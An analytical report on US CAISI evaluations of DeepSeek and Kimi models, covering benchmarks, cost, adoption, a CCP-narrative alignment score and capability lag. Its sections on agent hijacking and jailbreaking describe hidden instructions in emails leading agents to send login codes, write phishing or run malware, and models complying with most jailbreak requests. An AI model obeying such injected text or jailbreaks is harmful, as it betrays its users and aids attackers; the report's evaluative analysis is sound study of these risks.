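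Ticong (2025) reports in *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* that CAISI ran the weights itself instead of using DeepSeek's online service. The results therefore apply to the models and don't cover what DeepSeek's app does with users' data.

### Performance

Thirteen of the 19 benchmarks measured performance. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking*, from December 2025, lists scores on eight benchmarks for every model in the DeepSeek evaluation except GPT-5-mini. These are the percentages of tasks that four of them solved:

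| Benchmark | Type of task | GPT-5 | Opus 4 | gpt-oss | DeepSeek V3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-Bench | Exploiting known software flaws | 65.6 | 66.7 | 42.2 | 36.7 |
| Cybench | Hacking puzzles | 73.5 | 46.9 | 49.5 | 40.0 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing bugs in real programs | 63.0 | 66.7 | 42.6 | 54.8 |
| MMLU-Pro | General knowledge | 89.8 | 90.2 | 85.5 | 89.0 |
| MMMLU | General knowledge, several languages | 87.7 | 83.8 | 77.7 | 82.2 |
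| GPQA | Advanced science questions | 86.9 | 78.8 | 71.2 | 79.3 |
| SMT 2025 | Maths contest | 91.8 | 82.2 | 82.3 | 86.2 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | Maths contest | 91.9 | 66.7 | 72.9 | 77.6 |

NIST's summary says the best American model solved over 20% more software and hacking tasks than V3.1. Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns* gives the range as 20% to 80%. These percentages are relative to the number of tasks V3.1 solved. On SWE-bench Verified, Opus 4 scored 12 percentage points higher than V3.1, which means it solved 22% more tasks. On Cybench, GPT-5 scored 33.5 points higher and solved 84% more.

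The Tom's Hardware article *U.S. Commerce Sec. Lutnick says American AI dominates DeepSeek* wrongly applied the 20% to 80% range to American models in general. On MMLU-Pro, the best American model was only about one point ahead of DeepSeek.

No American model was far ahead on every benchmark. GPT-5 solved only 15% more tasks than V3.1 on SWE-bench Verified, and Opus 4 only 17% more on Cybench. V3.1 clearly beat Opus 4 in both maths contests. It also beat gpt-oss on six of the eight benchmarks, losing only on the two about hacking. On these scores alone, someone choosing a model to download in September 2025 had good reason to pick DeepSeek's.

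The software result is the most disputed. Lambert and Brand (2025), in *Latest open artifacts (#15)*, found that CAISI's scores for DeepSeek on MMLU-Pro and GPQA were close to DeepSeek's own, but that its SWE-bench Verified scores were far from them. They blamed the gap on a weak scaffold and concluded that CAISI had undersold DeepSeek's models. According to Daily Security Review, CAISI also noted such discrepancies in its report and attributed them to randomness and to differences in agent set-up, token budget, tools and dataset.

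Lambert and Brand are probably right that V3.1 could score higher than 54.8%. But a weak scaffold would probably lower the American models' scores too, so CAISI would have overstated the gap only if the scaffold lowered V3.1's score more than theirs.

### Cost

When V3.1 launched, Fortune reported that DeepSeek had priced it to undercut GPT-5. But list prices are per token, and a buyer pays for every token a model uses on a task, including those used in failed attempts. The cost of a solved task is therefore the cost of one attempt divided by the share of attempts that succeed.

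Suppose one model costs $0.50 per million tokens and another costs $1 (all figures here are invented). The first model uses 200,000 tokens per attempt and solves 40% of the tasks, so each attempt costs 10 cents and each solved task costs 25 cents. The second model uses 80,000 tokens per attempt and solves 50%, so each attempt costs 8 cents and each solved task costs 16 cents, which is 36% less despite the higher list price.

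CAISI compared V3.1 with GPT-5-mini because the two performed at a similar level, according to iHLS's *Study Flags Security Gaps and CCP Alignment in Chinese DeepSeek AI Models*. GPT-5-mini cost 35% less on average across the 13 performance benchmarks. Ticong writes that the comparison counted retries and tool use.

GPT-5-mini cost 35% less than DeepSeek V3.1, which means V3.1 cost 54% more, not 35% more as MeriTalk reported. If a task costs $1 with V3.1, it costs 65 cents with GPT-5-mini, and the 35-cent difference is 54% of 65 cents.

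The cost result depends largely on the choice of GPT-5-mini as the comparison. That choice makes sense for a buyer who is satisfied with V3.1's ability and wants the cheapest way to get it. A buyer choosing between V3.1 and the full GPT-5 would have to weigh GPT-5's ability to solve more tasks against its higher price per token, and V3.1 might well be cheaper for easy work that both can do. NIST goes beyond this evidence in its summary by stating that DeepSeek models cost more than "comparable U.S. models", since it supports this with only one pair.

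The cost result also became outdated quickly. DeepSeek released a newer model, V3.2-Exp, in the same week as the report. CryptoRank, citing the testing firm Artificial Analysis, says DeepSeek cut its official prices by more than half with its newer models, without losing performance. If the newer models used the same number of tokens, the $1 task would have cost less than 50 cents, below GPT-5-mini's 65 cents. In 2026, NIST itself found DeepSeek V4 Pro cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks.

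CryptoRank also objects that CAISI used the prices of online services, even though anyone can run DeepSeek's models on their own machines. Doing so could be cheaper for a company that keeps its machines busy all day, but a company with only occasional work could easily spend more on buying or renting the hardware than on the online service.

### Agent hijacking

In an agent hijacking attack, someone hides instructions in material that an AI agent will read, hoping the agent will follow them instead of its user's instructions. Suppose a shop owner has an agent answer customers' emails, and one email contains a line telling the agent to send the shop's login codes to a stranger. The agent may follow it without the owner ever seeing the line.

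CAISI tested the models with AgentDojo, an open-source framework from ETH Zurich. It simulates four settings in which people might use an agent: office work, travel, banking and the messaging service Slack. The agent has simulated tools in each. In CAISI's tests, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away users' login details, all inside the simulation.

R1-0528 was the hardest of the three DeepSeek models to hijack. Even so, agents built on it were on average 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions as agents built on GPT-5 or Opus 4.

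NIST's summary gives this ratio without the two rates behind it, so a reader can't tell how often the attacks worked. Rates of 12% and 1% would produce the same ratio as 60% and 5%, but most attacks on the shop owner's agent would fail at a rate of 12% and succeed at a rate of 60%.

Press accounts of the full report give the rates for two attacks, though on DeepSeek's other models. R1 tried to send out two-factor login codes in 37% of tests, about nine times the 4% rate for the American models, according to Ticong. V3.1 wrote phishing emails in 48% of hijacking attempts and the leading American model in none, according to Daily Security Review. The second gap is wider, at 48 percentage points against 33.

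Ratios like these also change a lot when the lower rate changes slightly. Suppose the 37% and 4% each came from 100 tests (an invented number). If one fewer attack had succeeded against the American models, the ratio would have risen from 9 to 12. Two more successes would have cut it to 6. The gap in percentage points would have changed much less, from 33 to either 34 or 31.

The "12 times" figure also leaves out gpt-oss. CAISI's report says only that gpt-oss "matched or exceeded" the robustness of all the DeepSeek models, so gpt-oss may have been no better than R1-0528. The figure supports a warning to anyone replacing GPT-5 or Opus 4 with a DeepSeek model in an agent that reads emails from outsiders, but it is much less useful for choosing between open-weight models.

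### Jailbreaking

The user is the victim of a hijacking attack but is usually the attacker in a jailbreak. CAISI used a well-known jailbreaking technique to give the models openly malicious requests about harmful biology, hacking and other cybercrime. R1-0528 responded to 94% of them, compared with 8% for the American models.

This ratio is also about 12, but here NIST published both rates. R1-0528 complied with about 94% of requests, and the American models complied with about 8%. Ticong reports similar figures for a narrower group of requests about phishing, malware and other restricted uses. DeepSeek complied with 95% to 100% of these, compared with 5% to 12% for the American models.

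CAISI's result shows that DeepSeek's refusals failed against an attack that takes almost no skill. The American models' 8% rate applies only to that one common technique, which their developers may have trained them to resist, so it doesn't show that they would withstand a skilled attacker. A persistent attacker would try other techniques, and AISI's tests suggest that one would eventually work.

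Other researchers had found the same weakness in R1 months earlier. Singer, Karbasi and colleagues at Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania attacked it with an automated jailbreaking method and 50 harmful prompts, and R1 blocked none of them. They ran the test before CAISI had that name, so their finding doesn't depend on trusting CAISI.

### Adoption

NIST reported that downloads of DeepSeek models from model-sharing sites had risen by nearly 1,000% since January 2025. It also listed adoption among the areas in which DeepSeek lagged behind American models. The two findings are compatible because downloads probably started from a low level, as R1 came out that January.

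Ticong gives a second measure from OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to many different models. V3.1 received 97.5 million queries there in its first four weeks, about 25% more than gpt-oss received in its first month. But gpt-oss, the American model, had at least twice as many first-month downloads as R1. This follows from NIST's report in December that Kimi K2 Thinking had 10% as many first-month downloads as R1 and less than 5% as many as gpt-oss.

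Chinese models other than DeepSeek's were spreading too. According to CryptoRank, the report found that developers had shared more modified models based on Alibaba's Qwen than on models from Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI combined.

Lambert and Brand, who publish their own download counts, got very different totals from CAISI's. CAISI's chart showed cumulative downloads, which keep rising even when people lose interest. It put OpenAI first, but only because it included GPT-2, a model from 2019. Lambert and Brand count only language models released after ChatGPT, and they leave out compressed copies of a model. They also remove sudden spikes, because one small Qwen model had spikes of more than 10 million downloads.

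Even an accurate download count would be a poor measure of use, because a company's servers may download the same file hundreds of times, while a single copy can serve thousands of customers. Download counts also leave out everyone who uses DeepSeek's own app. OpenRouter's figures are closer to actual use, but they cover only that company's customers. The adoption figures are good evidence that developers were increasingly interested in Chinese models, but they can't show how many hospitals, banks or government offices relied on one.

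### The report and the Commerce Secretary's statement

Commerce Secretary Lutnick said the report made clear that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". NIST put his statement above the findings in its announcement.

CAISI's report is much more cautious. It calls the results preliminary and says that its measurements "are known to have methodological limitations", according to MeriTalk. It adds that including a model does not imply an endorsement or a claim that the model is better than any other, on a specific task or in general. It says that the growing use of DeepSeek's models "may pose a risk" to developers, consumers and national security.

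"Dominates" is a fair description of the hacking scores. It doesn't fit general knowledge, where the best models were nearly level, or the maths contests, where V3.1 beat two of the three American models in the table. The phrase "foreign AI" is harder to defend, because the only foreign models CAISI tested were DeepSeek's. Its results don't cover French or Canadian models, and they cover other Chinese developers' models only in the adoption figures.

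How dangerous a DeepSeek model is depends on how it is used. The hijacking result is a serious concern for a bank that lets a DeepSeek agent read incoming emails and move money, but a student who runs V3.1 on a rented machine to practise maths has little reason to worry about it.

### Did critics have a point?

The harshest criticism came from Eric Hartford, who makes open models, including some that don't refuse requests. In *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, he called the report a political "hit piece".

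Hartford points out that the report contains no evidence of backdoors or spying, and that a model running on a person's own machine sends nothing to China. He is right that using DeepSeek's online service is a separate risk. But CAISI tested the weights directly, so its main security results don't depend on that service. Running the model locally doesn't prevent hijacking. If the shop owner's agent can send email, a hidden instruction can make it send the login codes to any address the attacker chooses. Hartford suggests monitoring the network while the model runs, but a model without tools would pass that test even if it were easy to hijack when used as an agent.

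Hartford also complains that CAISI compared DeepSeek with no other open models, and asks where Llama and Mistral were. The report did include one, gpt-oss, which Hartford mentions only to say that it is very easy to jailbreak. When CAISI used its jailbreaking technique, DeepSeek's models helped with most of the malicious requests, while gpt-oss did not. An open-weight model therefore doesn't have to be as easy to jailbreak as R1-0528.

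The comparison with gpt-oss is limited because it covers only one model, which was newer than R1-0528. Gizmodo reported that in Cisco's earlier tests, Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 failed 96% of the time, almost as often as R1, while OpenAI's closed-weight o1 failed about a quarter of the time. Those rates came from a different attack, so they can't be compared with CAISI's, but they suggest that weak safeguards would have looked less specific to Chinese models if CAISI had included Llama.

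A related objection is that CAISI compared downloaded DeepSeek models, which come without filters, with GPT-5 and Opus 4, which OpenAI and Anthropic can put filters around. Some of the difference in jailbreaking could therefore come from the filters rather than the models' training. The gpt-oss result is again the best check, and it suggests that training accounts for much of the difference, assuming CAISI ran gpt-oss without extra filters. The objection is stronger for hijacking, because CAISI reported only that gpt-oss was at least as robust as DeepSeek's models.

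A company that downloads DeepSeek can also add its own protection. Hartford recommends a second model that screens requests and answers. CAISI measured the risk without such protection, so its figures may overstate the risk of a carefully built product. A criminal who downloads the model can simply leave the filters out.

Hartford also says the report gave no method for its claim that DeepSeek costs more per token, but CAISI's claim was about the cost of completing tasks, and the report explains why it chose GPT-5-mini. He is right that outsiders can't repeat the private benchmarks, but many of the tests were public, including AgentDojo and all eight benchmarks in the table above. Another laboratory could rerun the public tests with a better scaffold and more open-weight models, which would settle much of the argument about the software scores and the missing comparisons.

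## How is a model scored for repeating Chinese Communist Party narratives?

CAISI asks a model about politically sensitive subjects and measures what share of the Chinese Communist Party's (CCP's) talking points its answers agree with. The average is the model's CCP alignment score. In the September 2025 evaluation, DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many "inaccurate and misleading" CCP narratives as the American models. That December, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking scored about 26% in Chinese and 7% in English. These results are good reasons to distrust some Chinese models on Chinese politics, but they are much weaker evidence of a security risk because the test doesn't measure how the answers affect readers.

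### From question to score

In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House asked for tests of Chinese models "for alignment with CCP talking points and censorship", as quoted by Lingua Sinica, a newsletter on Chinese media. Officials had already begun such tests, according to *US scrutinizes Chinese AI for ideological bias memo shows*, a Reuters story carried by The Standard earlier that month, which describes a memo about joint testing by the State and Commerce Departments. Officials asked Alibaba's Qwen 3 and DeepSeek's R1 standard lists of questions in Chinese and English. They scored whether the model engaged with each question and, if so, how closely its answer matched Beijing's talking points. The Chinese models were significantly more likely than American ones to take Beijing's side, for example over disputed islands in the South China Sea.

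CAISI's published test is similar:

1. CAISI prepares a set of questions. The 2025 set had 190 on Chinese history, politics and foreign relations, according to Daily Security Review, and the model had to answer in its own words.
2. Each question comes with CCP talking points that an answer might repeat.
3. The model answers in several languages. CAISI used English and Chinese at first, and added Spanish and Arabic in December.
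4. A grader marks which talking points the answer agrees with, and CAISI averages the shares.

The result depends heavily on who wrote the talking points and who checked them. NIST's summary of the DeepSeek evaluation does not name either group. Other federal agencies helped build some of CAISI's benchmarks, so the State Department may have contributed, but that is a guess based on the memo.

The questions range from the Tiananmen Square massacre to China's invasion of Vietnam in the 1970s, according to Remler (2026), in *Red Lines*, a report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. Suppose the question about Vietnam has these four talking points (all invented here):

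- China was defending its border against Vietnamese attacks.
- Vietnam's invasion of Cambodia left China no choice.
- China wanted no Vietnamese land.
- The war achieved everything China intended.

A model answers that China invaded in 1979 to punish Vietnam for overthrowing its ally in Cambodia, that both sides lost thousands of soldiers, and that China was defending its border. The answer agrees with one of the four talking points, so it scores 25%. If the model's answers to three other questions match no talking points, it averages 6.25% over the four questions.

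A more lenient grader might decide that the remark about Cambodia also matches a talking point, which would double the answer's score to 50%. Graders disagree about this kind of material. In *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026), a study of how models handle sensitive questions about China, a model and human graders sorted answers into eight categories and agreed only 54% to 57% of the time. If the categories were equally common, that would be a Cohen's kappa of about 0.5, close to the 0.52 of AISI's grader in 2024. In *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (2026), one judge model labelled 2,369 answers as aligned with the Chinese state and another labelled 2,862, or 21% more. Neither study used CAISI's grader, but both suggest large differences between models are more trustworthy than the exact percentages.

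### The 2025 results for DeepSeek

Remler gives the rates for the two R1 models, and Ticong gives those for V3.1:

| Model | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| R1 (January 2025) | 0.9% | 9.3% |
| R1-0528 (May 2025) | 15.9% | 25.7% |
| V3.1 (August 2025) | 5% | 12% |

The American models scored between 1.4% and 3.6%. If each of the 190 questions had four talking points, there would be 760 in all. R1-0528's answers in Chinese would have agreed with about 195 of them, R1's answers in English with about 7, and the American models' answers with 11 to 27.

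The results behind the headline figure of "four times" vary widely by model and language. V3.1's 12% in Chinese is four times an American score of 3%. R1-0528's score in Chinese is at least seven times that of any American model, while the original R1's score in English is lower than all of theirs. Someone using the original R1 in English faced little risk from the behaviour this test measures.

Ticong describes the rates as shares of responses, but by NIST's definition they are shares of talking points. With four talking points per question, a score of 12% could mean that about half of the answers matched one talking point each, or that 12% of the answers matched all four and the rest matched none. In the second case, far more answers would read like official statements.

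Remler argues that Chinese models become more aligned with the party with each new release. The Reuters memo made the same claim in July 2025, and R1-0528 was consistent with it. In June 2025, the China Media Project (2025) cited data from the non-profit SpeechMap.ai showing that R1-0528 was DeepSeek's most strictly controlled model so far and that it often gave template answers in the government's language. But in the evaluation that Remler cites as evidence of the trend, V3.1, which came out three months after R1-0528, scored less than half as high as R1-0528 in Chinese and less than a third as high in English.

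### Kimi K2 Thinking

Moonshot released Kimi K2 Thinking on 6 November 2025, and CAISI tested it that month. According to NIST, the model's answers agreed with about 26% of the talking points in Chinese, 7% in English and very few in Spanish or Arabic. Its Chinese answers matched party narratives about as closely as those of R1-0528, which NIST calls the most censored Chinese model CAISI had tested.

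CAISI had added questions and talking points since September, and NIST warns that the new scores are not directly comparable with the old ones. But Remler presents the old and new scores as one series and says both are based on 190 questions. Scores within the December chart are comparable because every model took the same enlarged test. The chart also includes Alibaba's Qwen3-Next-80B, which Remler puts at about 14%, well below Kimi.

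The gap between languages matters when choosing a model. Kimi's 26% should concern a news service for Chinese-speaking emigrants much more than a Spanish newspaper.

Part of this gap may come from the models' training data. Waight (2026) shows that media scripted and curated by the Chinese state appears in training data, and that further training on it makes an open-weight model more positive about China's leaders and institutions. According to Fortune (2026), the original model called China an autocracy, but after training on 64,000 state-scripted examples it described the country as democratic. American models also give answers more favourable to Beijing when asked in Chinese. Claude Sonnet's Chinese answer was rated more favourable than its English one 68.8% of the time.

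But training text alone probably doesn't explain the highest scores. No American model scored above 3.6% in CAISI's 2025 test, even though the test covered Chinese as well as English. China also requires its developers to make models reflect "core socialist values".

### "Censorship" and "alignment" are different things

NIST calls the December chart "CCP censorship evaluation results" and says higher means more censored, but the chart plots the CCP alignment score. A model that refuses to answer can be heavily censored without agreeing with the party about anything, and it would score zero under NIST's definition.

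The invented question about Vietnam shows how four kinds of answer could affect the score:

| What the model does | Its answer | Talking points matched |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses | It can't discuss the subject | 0 of 4 |
| Omits | It describes tension over Cambodia and never mentions the invasion | 0 of 4 |
| States a falsehood | No Chinese soldier entered Vietnam | 0 of 4 |
| Shares an opinion | It gives an accurate account, then concludes that Vietnam had left China no choice | 1 of 4 |

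Here the most informative answer gets the worst score. The false answer scores zero only because that falsehood isn't on the list. If it were, it would count the same as the opinion.

The Estonian Foreign Intelligence Service asked DeepSeek about a Chinese diplomat's remarks that had drawn reactions from the Baltic states, and DeepSeek often replied that it was unable to answer. When asked whether Estonia's foreign ministry had ever criticised China, it described mutually beneficial relations and left out the criticism. NewsGuard, a company that tracks false claims, asked five Chinese chatbots whether Taiwan had revoked the citizenship of Huang An, a pro-China singer. Three repeated the false claim that it had. Answers are harder to mark as true or false when a model takes a side in a political argument, for example by backing Beijing's claim to a disputed island.

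Omission may be the most important thing CAISI's measure misses. In the study of vision-language models, which read images as well as text, 75% of the state-aligned answers substituted other material for the sensitive point, 52% endorsed the state's position and 15% deflected. An answer could do more than one of these. A test that counts only agreement would miss any substitution that avoids the listed talking points.

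Some testers distinguish these behaviours. The officials in the Reuters memo first recorded whether a model engaged, then scored its agreement. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* counts refusals separately and rates the other answers from 1, for neutral information, to 5, for propaganda that denies established facts. CAISI could publish its results in the same way, with a separate count for omissions.

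### Is a high score a security risk?

NIST's September 2025 warning about DeepSeek's models covered censorship as well as security flaws. The House Select Committee on the CCP (2025) had gone further that April, calling DeepSeek a "profound threat" partly because its model "covertly censors and manipulates information". Remler makes the argument at greatest length. It depends on four claims:

1. The bias is in the weights, so a downloaded copy keeps it.
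2. Many people outside China use the models, sometimes without knowing it.
3. The bias appears in the languages and tasks those people use.
4. It changes what they believe or do in ways that help the Chinese state.

**There is good evidence that the bias is in the weights.** CAISI ran DeepSeek's models on its own machines, where DeepSeek's online filters couldn't affect the answers. Remler cites research in which DeepSeek V3 still followed the party's line on Taiwan and Tiananmen when used through Microsoft's cloud. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) identified a "Chinese government alignment" feature, a pattern of activity inside the model, in both a DeepSeek R1 model and Qwen3. The study turned the feature up and down and measured the effect on answers to 30 neutral questions.

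Some of R1's behaviour may, however, depend on how a company serves it. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) compared R1 with other models on 100 questions about subjects that are sensitive in China. R1 differed significantly from them, but a copy hosted by Amazon did not. CAISI's score of 0.9% for R1 in English also suggests that the original model's weights contained less of this bias than its reputation implied.

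It is plausible that people use Chinese models without knowing it, but the scale is unclear. Remler reports that the coding tools Cursor and Windsurf had built in models from Zhipu, now Z.ai, and that users noticed when Chinese characters appeared in the tools' output. Kimi K2 Thinking, however, had few downloads in its first month.

**Whether the bias reaches ordinary tasks depends on the model and the task.** It can appear even when users don't ask about subjects like Tiananmen Square, which programmers rarely do. When CEIAS, a Central European institute that studies Asia, asked about human rights, opposition and minorities in other countries, Kimi switched to CCP messaging in about a third of its answers on sensitive topics and DeepSeek in about a quarter. Remler also cites the security firm CrowdStrike, which found that R1 was up to 50% more likely to write code with severe security flaws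 when a prompt mentioned subjects the party considers sensitive. The CCP alignment score doesn't measure this effect, which would be a security problem in the ordinary sense.

**The effect on people is the weakest part of the argument.** CAISI tested only the models' answers, so its score can't show that anyone who read them changed their mind. Hartford objects that a model trained on Chinese data will naturally reflect Chinese perspectives, and that this "is not a security vulnerability". He is right that it is unlike agent hijacking. Remler replies that widespread use would make the party's view the default, in ways users may never recognise as political. This could be a danger if millions of people relied on such a model for news or teaching, but a test of 190 questions can't show how likely it is.

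#### Who decides what is misleading?

A government is not a neutral judge of whether its rival's narratives are "inaccurate and misleading". Some talking points are easy to judge, because there is overwhelming evidence that the Chinese military killed protesters in 1989. Others, such as the one about Cambodia, mix fact with judgement. NIST's summaries don't include the list of talking points, so readers can't tell how many are of each kind.

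The American models' scores are a partial check on whether the list is full of ordinary facts. If it were, those models would presumably have matched far more than 3.6% of it. The check is only partial because the models may reflect the same assumptions as the people who wrote the list. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* avoids the need for an official list of truths by measuring how far a model's answers differ from those of other models. The result still depends on which models are used for comparison. Most of them are Western, and a Chinese set might give different results.

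#### Would American models repeat American narratives?

Hartford complains that CAISI didn't test American models for American bias. CAISI asked American and Chinese models the same questions, but those questions were about the CCP's claims, so they can't show whether a model repeats the US government's claims. A test for American bias could ask every model about, say, Iraq's weapons programmes before the 2003 war, and count the official American claims each one repeated.

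CAISI began with Chinese models because the White House asked only for an evaluation of those, and because Chinese law imposes political rules on developers. That doesn't help a journalist in Kenya who is choosing between an American and a Chinese model and wants to know the slant of both. American developers can also change a model's politics. Reuters noted that xAI's chatbot Grok began endorsing Hitler after Elon Musk announced changes to it.

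#### Can users train the bias away?

Users can reduce this censorship. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) describes how independent groups altered DeepSeek's R1 without retraining it from scratch. One method finds and removes the parameters most associated with censorship. Its developers report that the model then answers sensitive questions and performs almost as well on benchmarks as before. *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* (Albergotti, 2026) describes a model that researchers trained from one of DeepSeek's. The original model's answer was that there was no evidence of Uyghur detention camps, while the new model's answer acknowledged "internment-type facilities".

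In the Swedish Psychological Defence Agency's *Guided Intelligence*, however, researchers consistently found that other developers building on Chinese models struggled to remove the party's guidance. The findings may conflict less than they seem to, because a model that has stopped refusing questions can still repeat the official account. A company that retrains a Chinese model should therefore check the content of its answers as well as whether it answers.

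Retraining also doesn't help people who don't know which model they are using. The option to retrain weakens the case against letting skilled developers build on Chinese models, but it helps customers much less when a company installs one unchanged.

### Why do the 2026 reports have no score?

CAISI published no CCP alignment score in its 2026 reports on DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2. The GLM-5.2 report covers only capabilities, security and safeguards, with no explanation for leaving out political answers. The joint assessment of Kimi K3 covered only cyber capabilities, according to NIST. CAISI may have narrowed its work to the risks it considers most urgent, or it may have run the political test and kept the results private, but these reports don't show which.

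As a result, the reports can't show whether DeepSeek's newer models continued the fall from R1-0528 to V3.1. *InfoOps Bench* (2026), an outside test of whether models help with influence campaigns, gives a partial answer. It included 50 factual claims critical of China. DeepSeek V4 Flash complied with 96% of requests about harmless political claims but only 18% of those about the China-critical ones. The drop was 55 percentage points for V4 Pro and less than 10 points for ten of the 19 models tested. Claude Opus 5 complied more often when the claims were critical of China.

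These figures measure refusal, which CAISI's score mostly doesn't count. At least some of the blocking in that test also came from a provider's filter. V4 Pro could refuse often and still repeat few talking points, or it could answer more freely when run on a private machine.

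## How do testers work out how many months one model is behind another?

Testers place many models on a single scale of ability and then check when the leading models reached the level of the one they are testing. The capability lag is the time between the release of the first leading model at that level and the release of the tested model. In its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, published on 1 May, CAISI (2026) put the model about eight months behind the leading American models, close to GPT-5. On the benchmarks that DeepSeek had chosen, V4 Pro looked more like American models that were two months old. Most of the difference between these estimates comes from three difficult tests, two of which were held-out (private) benchmarks.

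### Why raw scores don't give a date

Five months earlier, CAISI had published scores for Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking without turning them into months. NIST called it the most capable Chinese model at its release, but only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1. The table gives its scores and how far they were from those of two earlier models, in percentage points:

| Benchmark | Kimi K2 Thinking | Compared with GPT-5 | Compared with DeepSeek V3.1 |
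|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-Bench (software flaws) | 50.5% | −15.1 | +13.8 |
| Cybench (hacking puzzles) | 40.0% | −33.5 | 0 |
| SWE-bench Verified (bug fixing) | 56.2% | −6.8 | +1.4 |
| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) | 89.3% | −0.5 | +0.3 |
| MMMLU (knowledge, several languages) | 83.2% | −4.5 | +1.0 |
| GPQA (advanced science) | 83.8% | −3.1 | +4.5 |
| SMT 2025 (maths) | 93.1% | +1.3 | +6.9 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (maths) | 84.3% | −7.6 | +6.7 |

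The estimated gap depends on the test. When Kimi came out, it had caught up with the three-month-old GPT-5 on SMT 2025, but it was still behind Opus 4, which was more than five months old, on Cybench. Averaging the eight scores wouldn't solve this problem, because a five-point gain means much more on a test where models already score 90% than on one where they score about 50%.

### The formula

Item response theory (IRT) is a statistical method from school and psychological testing. It estimates the ability of the test-takers and the difficulty of the questions together, from a table of right and wrong answers. CAISI treats each model as a student and each benchmark task as a question. It uses the simplest version, the one-parameter model:

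p = σ(θ − δ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here θ is the model's ability, δ is the task's difficulty and p is the chance that the model solves the task. The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability. A model whose ability equals the task's difficulty has a 50% chance of solving it. The chance is 73% if the model's ability is one unit above the difficulty and 88% if it is two units above.

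The abilities and difficulties are unknown at the start, so a computer searches for the values that best reproduce the results. A task that almost every model solves gets a low difficulty. CAISI fitted the formula to results from 35 models on 16 benchmarks. The models don't all have to take the same tests, as long as the tests overlap. For example, CAISI ran only some of its hacking puzzles on V4 Pro and used IRT to estimate the score for the full set.

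Two models are easier to compare using odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. Under this formula, a model's odds on a task are e^(θ − δ). When two models attempt the same task, its difficulty cancels, so the ratio of their odds depends only on the difference in their abilities.

CAISI then converts ability into points, so that a lead of 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. One unit of θ is about 174 points. CAISI calls its scores "Elo" after the chess rating system, which uses the same convention.

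GPT-5.5 scored 1260 and V4 Pro scored 800. This 460-point difference means GPT-5.5's odds of solving a task are 10^(460/400), or about 14, times as high. If V4 Pro solves a task half the time, its odds are 1 to 1 and GPT-5.5's are about 14 to 1, a 93% chance of success. The same lead raises a 10% chance to 61% and a 90% chance to 99%.

This calculation works for a single task but not for a benchmark's average score. Suppose V4 Pro has a 95% chance of solving each task in half of a benchmark and a 5% chance of solving each of the rest, for an average of 50%. GPT-5.5 would solve nearly all of the easy tasks but only 43% of the hard ones. Its average would be 71%, not the 93% that the calculation gives when applied to V4 Pro's average.

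### From points to months

CAISI plots each model's score against its release date and draws one straight line through the leading American models and another through the leading Chinese ones. A model counts as leading if it scored higher than every earlier model from its country. CAISI said in July 2026 that the lines start at the release of OpenAI's o1, when leading models began to reason at length before answering. The lag is the horizontal distance between the lines, in months.

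If the American line rose by 50 points a month (an invented figure), a Chinese model 400 points below it would be eight months behind. At 80 points a month, the same model would be only five months behind. The margin of error on V4 Pro's score, 28 points either way, would change the lag by about half a month at the slower rate. The slope of the line therefore affects the lag more than small errors in the model's score do. CAISI gives margins of error for its scores but not for its eight-month estimate.

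There is independent support for using a straight line. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into its own index of ability, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The best score on it has risen steadily by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. (Epoch's points are not the same size as CAISI's.)

A simpler way is to find the American model with the most similar score and count the months between the two releases. For V4 Pro that model is GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025. DeepSeek released V4 Pro in late April 2026, so this method gives almost the same answer.

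The two methods can also give different results. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models had been on average 8 points and four months behind the best closed-weight ones. At the long-term rate of 14 points a year, an 8-point gap would equal about seven months. The measured lag was shorter, probably because the leading closed-weight models had recently improved faster than that rate.

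A lag of eight months means that American models reached the same ability eight months earlier. Catching up could take China more or less time than that, depending on how fast its models improve from now on. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the commentator scaling01 (2026) used Epoch's index to estimate that Kimi K3 was about six months behind the American trend line, but that Chinese models would not match Anthropic's Mythos Preview until about March 2027, 11 months after its release.

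### What CAISI found about DeepSeek V4 Pro

V4 Pro was the most capable Chinese model CAISI had tested. These are the percentages of tasks that each model solved:

| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini | V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking puzzles) | 71 | 46 | 32 | 32 |
| SWE-bench Verified (bug fixing) | 81 | 79 | 73 | 74 |
| PortBench (rewriting programs), held-out | 78 | 60 | 41 | 44 |
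| FrontierScience (expert science) | 79 | 72 | 74 | 74 |
| GPQA-Diamond (advanced science) | 96 | 91 | 87 | 90 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles), held-out | 79 | 63 | – | 46 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (maths) | 100 | 92 | 90 | 97 |
| PUMaC 2024 (maths) | 96 | 95 | 93 | 96 |
| SMT 2025 (maths) | 99 | 94 | 92 | 96 |
| **Points** | **1260** | **999** | **749** | **800** |

Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in February 2026, less than three months before V4 Pro. V4 Pro scored lower than Opus 4.6 by 16 percentage points on PortBench, 17 on ARC-AGI-2 and 14 on CTF-Archive. But on the other six benchmarks, V4 Pro averaged 87.8% and Opus 4.6 averaged 87.2%. Someone who saw only those six would conclude that DeepSeek had caught up with Opus 4.6.

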